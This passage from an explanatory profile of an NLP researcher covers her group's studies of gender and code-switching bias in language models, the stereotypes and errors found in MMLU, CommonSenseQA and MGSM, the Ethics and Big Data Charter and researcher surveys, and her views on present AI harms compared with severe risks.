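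For the clinical cases, Ducel and colleagues recommended giving the patient's gender in the prompt, which lets whoever assembles the collection choose the gender and explain the choice. However, about 12% of the cases did not follow the gender in the prompt. This rose to almost 24% for breast cancer, mostly because the model described a woman when the prompt specified a man.

### Prompts in two languages

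A prompt can also suggest a person's background without naming it. Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, as in Spanglish (Spanish and English) and Hinglish (Hindi and English). In *Code-switching as a Bias Indicator in LLMs*, the study that grew out of master's projects in Nancy, Ducel, Névéol and colleagues (2026) tested whether such switching in a prompt affects the text that three popular large language models produce.

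They generated more than 84,000 pairs of texts, each with one text from a mixed-language prompt and one from a single-language prompt, and compared the two for meaning, sentiment and known stereotypes. About half of the pairs differed in meaning, and a quarter could harm Indian or Hispanic people.

The second figure is better evidence of bias than the first, because a model can give different answers even to the same prompt. It still measures possible harm by the researchers' criteria, not harm to actual users. The study extends the group's work beyond gender and to prompts that never mention a social group.

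### Today's assistants

The cover letters and clinical cases came from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the French CrowS-Pairs scores came from even older models that cannot hold a conversation. The clinical study excluded commercial models available only through a company's servers because the researchers could not control those models' additional training closely enough. The exact ratios therefore do not apply to the leading assistants of 2026.

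The general pattern probably carries over to more recent models, though perhaps in a weaker form. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) compared six of them in four languages. On its measure of gender bias in French, the three open models averaged 0.320 and the three commercial ones 0.180. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) tested models on French patient records and found that the models relied on stereotypes when they made decisions involving gender.

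MascuLead found that training models to follow instructions was associated with larger gender gaps. In the clinical study, however, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B ignored the gender in the prompt about equally often. Both had received the same extra training on clinical cases, which may have reduced any difference between them.

### Bias in the tests themselves

Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, and sometimes also use them for training. In *Les benchmarks sont une source de biais des LLM*, Ducel, Digoin-Caparros and colleagues read more than 15,000 questions from three well-known benchmarks. MMLU covers 57 academic and professional subjects, CommonSenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MGSM consists of school mathematics problems. The team presented the work in French in summer 2026 and in English at EMNLP, a major NLP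 conference, the same year.

Five annotators from three parts of the world read the questions and marked 207 in MMLU, or 1.48%, as containing a stereotype. They marked 9.21% of the questions in CommonSenseQA, but this figure includes cultural and political bias, such as questions that only someone familiar with the United States could answer. They found one case in MGSM, a problem about "240 Asians" in a race that assumes everyone who is not Japanese must be Chinese.

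Just over half of the stereotyped MMLU questions contained quotations. One quotes ancient Chinese advice to wives and asks what the passage expects of women. A history exam could reasonably include a sexist text, since asking about it is different from endorsing it. Ducel and colleagues replied that the designers still chose whom to quote, and more than 90% of the people quoted were men.

Their evidence of plain mistakes is harder to dispute. They found errors in 8 of MMLU's 21 questions on HIV, including one whose only answer choices were that the virus infects only gay people, only males, only females or every country in the world. In CommonSenseQA, 49% of the test questions had a defect, most often more than one acceptable answer, so a model can be marked wrong for giving a correct answer.

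The French title states that benchmarks are a source of bias in language models, while the English title is a question, *Are Benchmarks a Source of Bias in LLMs?* The question fits the evidence better, because the team showed that the benchmarks contain bias but did not measure how much of it models acquire when developers train on them or compete for high scores. The team published corrected versions of all three benchmarks and recommended that developers run bias tests alongside any general benchmark.

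## What has she done and said about the ethics of AI?

Fort's first practical project on ethics was the Ethics and Big Data Charter, a questionnaire that the provider of a dataset fills in and signs. After criticising the pay on Mechanical Turk, she and several colleagues wrote it so that anyone who used a corpus could find out who had made it and on what terms. Fort later surveyed NLP researchers about ethics, sat on committees that review papers for ethical problems, and began to speak in public about the dangers of language models.

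### The Ethics and Big Data Charter

Couillault led the group that wrote the Charter, and Fort took part for ATALA, the French NLP association. *La Charte Éthique et Big Data* (Fort and Couillault, 2013) lists the other founding bodies as AFCP, a speech research association; Aproged, a digital content association; and Cap Digital, an agency that screens French research projects.

*The Ethics and Big Data Charter*, the English version by Adda, Ayache and colleagues, contains questions about where the data came from, who owns the rights and which laws apply. If people created or changed the data, the provider must describe their skills and contracts and say whether they were paid by the hour or by the task. For crowdsourced data, the provider must also name the platform and say how it selected workers and how much it paid them. Other questions cover consent, anonymisation and quality checks,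 and a provider who made no formal checks must explain why.

The Charter sets no minimum wage and forbids nothing. Three of its writers and a colleague wrote in *Faire du TAL sur des données personnelles* (de Mazancourt, Couillault and colleagues, 2015) that the Charter does not guarantee ethical data but gives users enough information to judge for themselves.

Users rarely had that information. In *Evaluating Corpora Documentation with regards to the Ethics and Big Data Charter*, Couillault, Fort and colleagues (2014) took the language resources cited most often in conference papers and looked for answers to the Charter's questions about each one. They read only each resource's website and one or two main articles, because they wanted to know what a user could easily find.

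| Information | Resources considered | Share that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| A person to contact | All | 100% |
| How the makers transformed the data | All | 81% |
| The licence | All | 50% |
| Whether anyone checked the quality | All | 38% |
| The workers' skills | Those involving human work (71%) | 39% |
| The workers' type of contract | Those involving human work | 0% |
| The workers' type of pay | Those involving human work | 0% |

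Crowdsourced resources, 11% of the total, reported pay somewhat more often, with a third of them doing so. But all the percentages for this group are thirds, so they may come from only a handful of resources. Missing information does not show that anyone was badly paid. These gaps tend to carry over to later resources, because three quarters of the resources reused earlier ones and information missing from the first description is hard to add later.

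Cap Digital adopted the Charter and put a form online for companies proposing projects. But Fort and Couillault admitted in *Yes, We Care! Results of the Ethics and Natural Language Processing Surveys* (2016) that people had seldom used the Charter to document language resources. They thought talking about it had at least made researchers more interested in ethics.

The gaps the Charter addressed remain. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the ACL's main venues between 2018 and 2025. Papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7%, and they often left out pay. Reporting improved over the period, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that a checklist the ACL introduced in 2022 caused a substantial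 immediate improvement, and progress was slower afterwards. This is discouraging for the Charter too, since it also relies on asking researchers to disclose what they did.

De Mazancourt and colleagues also considered the problem of personal data while preparing a second version of the Charter. Removing names from a text may not hide who is speaking. In a collection of interviews from Orléans, one speaker mentions a father who founded the largest ophthalmology practice in the city. Anyone who knows the city could work out the family's name. In *Éthique et traitement automatique des langues*, Fort and Amblard (2018) used the same example and called complete anonymisation impossible by definition.

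### The survey of researchers

Fort and Couillault ran their survey in 2015, first among French-speaking researchers and then internationally. In all, 102 people completed the French version and 200 the international one. These were some of the results:

| Answer | French survey | International survey |
|---|---|---|
| The programmes I teach in have no ethics class | 69.6% | 67.5% |
| I know how data producers were paid in my projects | 56.9% | 67.5% |
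| I have refused a project for ethical reasons | 40.2% | 23.5% |
| The public does not understand the limits and possibilities of our tools | 75.5% | 91% |
| Conferences should include ethics in their calls for papers | 59.8% | 77% |

The first row understates the lack of ethics teaching. In the international survey, 12.5% of respondents chose "not applicable" and 1% preferred not to answer. Among those who answered yes or no, 78% had no ethics class in their programmes.

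The difference over refused projects is less certain. Fort and Couillault suggested that European funders' ethics forms might explain it. But the French question asked about projects that respondents had "refused or limited", while the English one asked only about refusals, so the wording could account for some of the gap.

Of the international respondents, 52.5% considered themselves responsible for the uses of what they created. The French figure was 75.5%, but it combines several answers, including the 40.2% who said this was definitely their own role and the 34.3% who said the whole team shared it.

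Most researchers who answered said they knew how data producers were paid, yet almost none of the documentation examined in the 2014 study of corpora gave this information. Fort and Couillault thought researchers might not consider it relevant to a scientific article.

They acknowledged that they had written the survey in a hurry, that its questions favoured a concern for ethics, and that some respondents misunderstood the one about whistleblowing. They still called the French sample representative because it was about half the size of the audience at the main French conference. Size does not make a sample of volunteers representative, and people who already cared about ethics were probably more likely to answer.

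### Workshops, committees and courses

The survey was part of a wider effort to make ethics a normal subject in NLP. In 2014, Fort co-organised a study day that her biography for Ergo'IA 2023, where she gave a keynote, describes as the first colloquium on the subject. Participants at a 2015 workshop called ETeRNAL suggested a blog to share experience and correct the public's impression of what NLP programs could do, and Fort and her colleagues created *Éthique et TAL*. The special issue of the journal *TAL* came out in 2016, with an introduction subtitled "between truisms and taboos".

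By July 2018, Fort and Amblard noted, specialist workshops on ethics were receiving fewer submissions, but several large conferences listed the subject in their general calls for papers. They also thought researchers had favourite topics, or "totems", such as reproducibility and gender bias, and avoided "taboos", such as the working conditions of the people who make corpora. Fort has since done much of her own research on gender bias, though she still raises working conditions in her talks.

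Conferences also began to review papers for ethical problems. Fort worked on the ethics committees of EMNLP 2020 and NAACL 2021, two of the field's main meetings. NAACL's *Ethics Committee* page also lists Amblard and Cohen, with whom she had already written about ethics.

Fort co-chaired the ACL's ethics committee from 2021 to 2025. ACL now lists her among the committee's past members, and its list of officers for 2026 names Min-Yen Kan and Aurélie Névéol as co-chairs, so biographies that still give Fort the title are out of date. The committee writes guidelines and coordinates ethical reviewing with the organisers of each conference, according to ACL's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026). In *Call for Participation in the 2022 ACL Ethics Survey*, Fort (2022) asked researchers to help the committee develop a unified approach. She and Björn Ross of the University of Edinburgh have also served as ethics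 chairs for an ACL conference, according to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*. Ethics chairs find qualified reviewers for papers that raise concerns and advise the people who decide which papers to accept.

From 2020 to 2023, Fort was the ethics adviser to AI-PROFICIENT, a European project on AI in manufacturing. She also sat on the Sorbonne's research ethics committee from 2019 to 2022.

In late 2022 she helped coordinate "Think before loading", a course in which doctoral students wrote dystopian stories based on their own research. In a preface to a collection of students' stories, most likely from this course, Fort wrote that two days of creative writing had made ethical questions more vivid for them and that all their feedback was positive. Her account, written as an organiser, covers how students felt about the course but not whether they later changed their research. According to Loria,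 Fort places her hopes mainly in younger people, whom she considers more sensitive to these issues.

### Duties and consequences

Philosophers distinguish consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, from deontological ethics, which judges them by duties and rules. Fort and Amblard thought that ethical discussion in NLP was often consequentialist, with questions such as whether a program that detects people's opinions threatens their privacy, or whether a device for disabled people helps them in the long run.

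They added questions about how people make and use a system, including whether those who supplied the data consented, whether anyone recognises their work, and whether a company's test of its product is an evaluation or an advertisement. They also pointed out that users increasingly supply the data that improves a system, often without realising it, so the distinction between using a tool and producing it is fading. In *Ethics and Natural Language Processing (NLP)*, Fort (2021) called this approach "a deontological, systemic view".

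The Charter fits this approach well, because its questions about contracts and consent matter even if a corpus never harms anyone. Her later arguments rely more on consequences. In *Enjeux éthiques des grands modèles de langue*, Fort (2025) recommended weighing the benefits and risks of language models for society as a whole, including their effects on users' skills, relationships and working conditions. She therefore seems to have combined reasoning about duties with reasoning about consequences.

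### The dangers she emphasises

In her 2024 interview with Loria, Fort said that people had somewhat exaggerated AI's capacities. She said the real danger was developers' neglect of ethics and the resulting harm to society and the environment. The article contrasted her view with fears that ChatGPT would threaten certain professions, and it did not discuss AI escaping human control.

Fort's interest in ethics began with labour, and so do her social examples. In *Interroger l'IA et ses effets*, Fort (2026) cited reporting on Kenyan workers who filtered violent material for OpenAI. She called this a colonialist approach, in which companies send unbearable content to countries with weaker social rights, where people sort it for very low wages.

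She also argues that companies overstate how many languages their models cover. One of her examples is m2m100, a translation model whose developers listed Breton among its 100 languages. Given a Breton sentence about language as a world in which a person lives and struggles, the model produced French nonsense about a man who "a laissé le coucher" (roughly, "left bedtime") and repeated the phrase. The example shows that a model may fail in a language its developers list, but one sentence from an older model is weak evidence of how well today's assistants handle Breton.

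Fort told Loria that the models' use of energy and natural resources was catastrophic, and that society would soon have to choose between hospitals and data centres. The evidence in her slides is more limited. She cites a 2019 study of the carbon emissions from training language models and adds that such measurements cover only one of four sources of emissions. That is a good reason to think the figures were too low, but it does not establish that society will face such a choice.

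Fort's example of lost skills comes from breast cancer screening. In her November 2025 slides, she said that a second reading of the mammogram finds 6% of the cancers diagnosed in France. The experts who do these readings learned by examining thousands of simpler images, which models now analyse instead. If trainees no longer practise on the easy cases, there may eventually be too few experts for the difficult ones, though this is still a prediction.

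Fort rejects what she calls the illusion that technology can solve all the problems it creates. She still supports technical research, and in the same Loria interview she called for better evaluation, methods for reducing bias and models that use fewer resources. But she objects to relying on such work alone, without first measuring the problems or asking who builds the systems.

### Language models as "situated tools"

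Fort sums up much of this by calling language models "outils situés" (situated tools), meaning that particular people made them in particular places for particular purposes. She gave four reasons in both the 2025 and 2026 talks: most of the models are commercial products, very homogeneous teams create them, they are centred on English, and researchers do not yet really know how to evaluate them.

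The last point is that no fixed set of tests can cover every use of a general model, because its designers can't predict them all. Evaluation campaigns in the 1980s and 1990s gave every competitor one task, one reference answer and one measure, but a general model can do many tasks, and its users invent more. Fort compares such a model to a hairdryer, which people also use to loosen glued plastic pipes.

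Commercial secrecy makes evaluation harder still. Fort noted in 2025 that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT in blog posts and Mistral had announced its models in press releases, and that neither company had published much research about them. She connected this to *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies' presence in NLP research that she wrote with Mohamed Abdalla, Névéol, Ducel and others. According to Fort, these companies produce most of the large models and are also everywhere in the field that might assess them.

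She also sees political pressure on research, which is the subject of her 2025 paper with Martin and Micoulaud-Franchi. She ended both talks with a list of words that, according to *The New York Times*, the Trump administration had banned. In the heading, she wrote that publishing on these subjects was now forbidden in the United States and asked whether France would be next. Her claim goes further than the newspaper's article, which was about the language of federal agencies and not a general ban on publishing. Restrictions on the agencies' vocabulary can still affect researchers who depend on them for money or data.

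In June 2026 Fort proposed changing the vocabulary of the debate. She suggested saying "progress" instead of "innovation", "diversity" instead of "sovereignty", "languages" instead of "language", and "to be evaluated" instead of "inevitable".

### Severe risks from AI

The same talk, at Sciences Po in Paris on 11 June 2026, included a slide headed "Les enjeux (chiffon rouge)", or "The issues at stake (red rag)". A red rag here means something that distracts attention. The slide linked to a TED article about how advances in AI could ultimately destroy us. The next part of the talk was titled "Les vrais enjeux (aujourd'hui)", or "The real issues (today)". Fort gives no argument against this fear in the slides, and the word "today" leaves open whether she thinks it could become a real issue later.

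People who take the fear seriously reply that AI systems are becoming able to do long and difficult work, and that developers may not be able to control them. They think the danger matters today even if the harm lies in the future, because developers would need to learn how to control such systems before building them.

Newer evidence from annotation, Fort's speciality, counts against her 2024 statement about exaggerated capacities. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested language models on extracting details from papers, the best one matched the researchers' final labels 79.9% of the time, while researchers working separately agreed with each other 79.2% of the time. This result covers only one task and does not show whether developers can control such models. Individual products may still fall short of their advertising, as in her Breton example.

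Her claims about present harms do not depend on how capable the models are. A content moderator in Kenya can be underpaid however well the model performs, and a more capable model may spread biased advice further because more people trust it. Neither present harms nor the possibility of severe risks is evidence against the other. Her ranking of the two remains in dispute, and she does not defend it in her slides.

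Part of her reasoning supports the other side. If researchers cannot properly evaluate general models or predict how people will use them, they also have little reason to be confident that the models' most dangerous uses are remote.

Fort does not appear to have written at length about catastrophic risk or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Loria lists her recorded talks and interviews, and none of the titles mention either subject. The talks and interviews mostly concern ethics in NLP, crowdsourcing and conversational agents.
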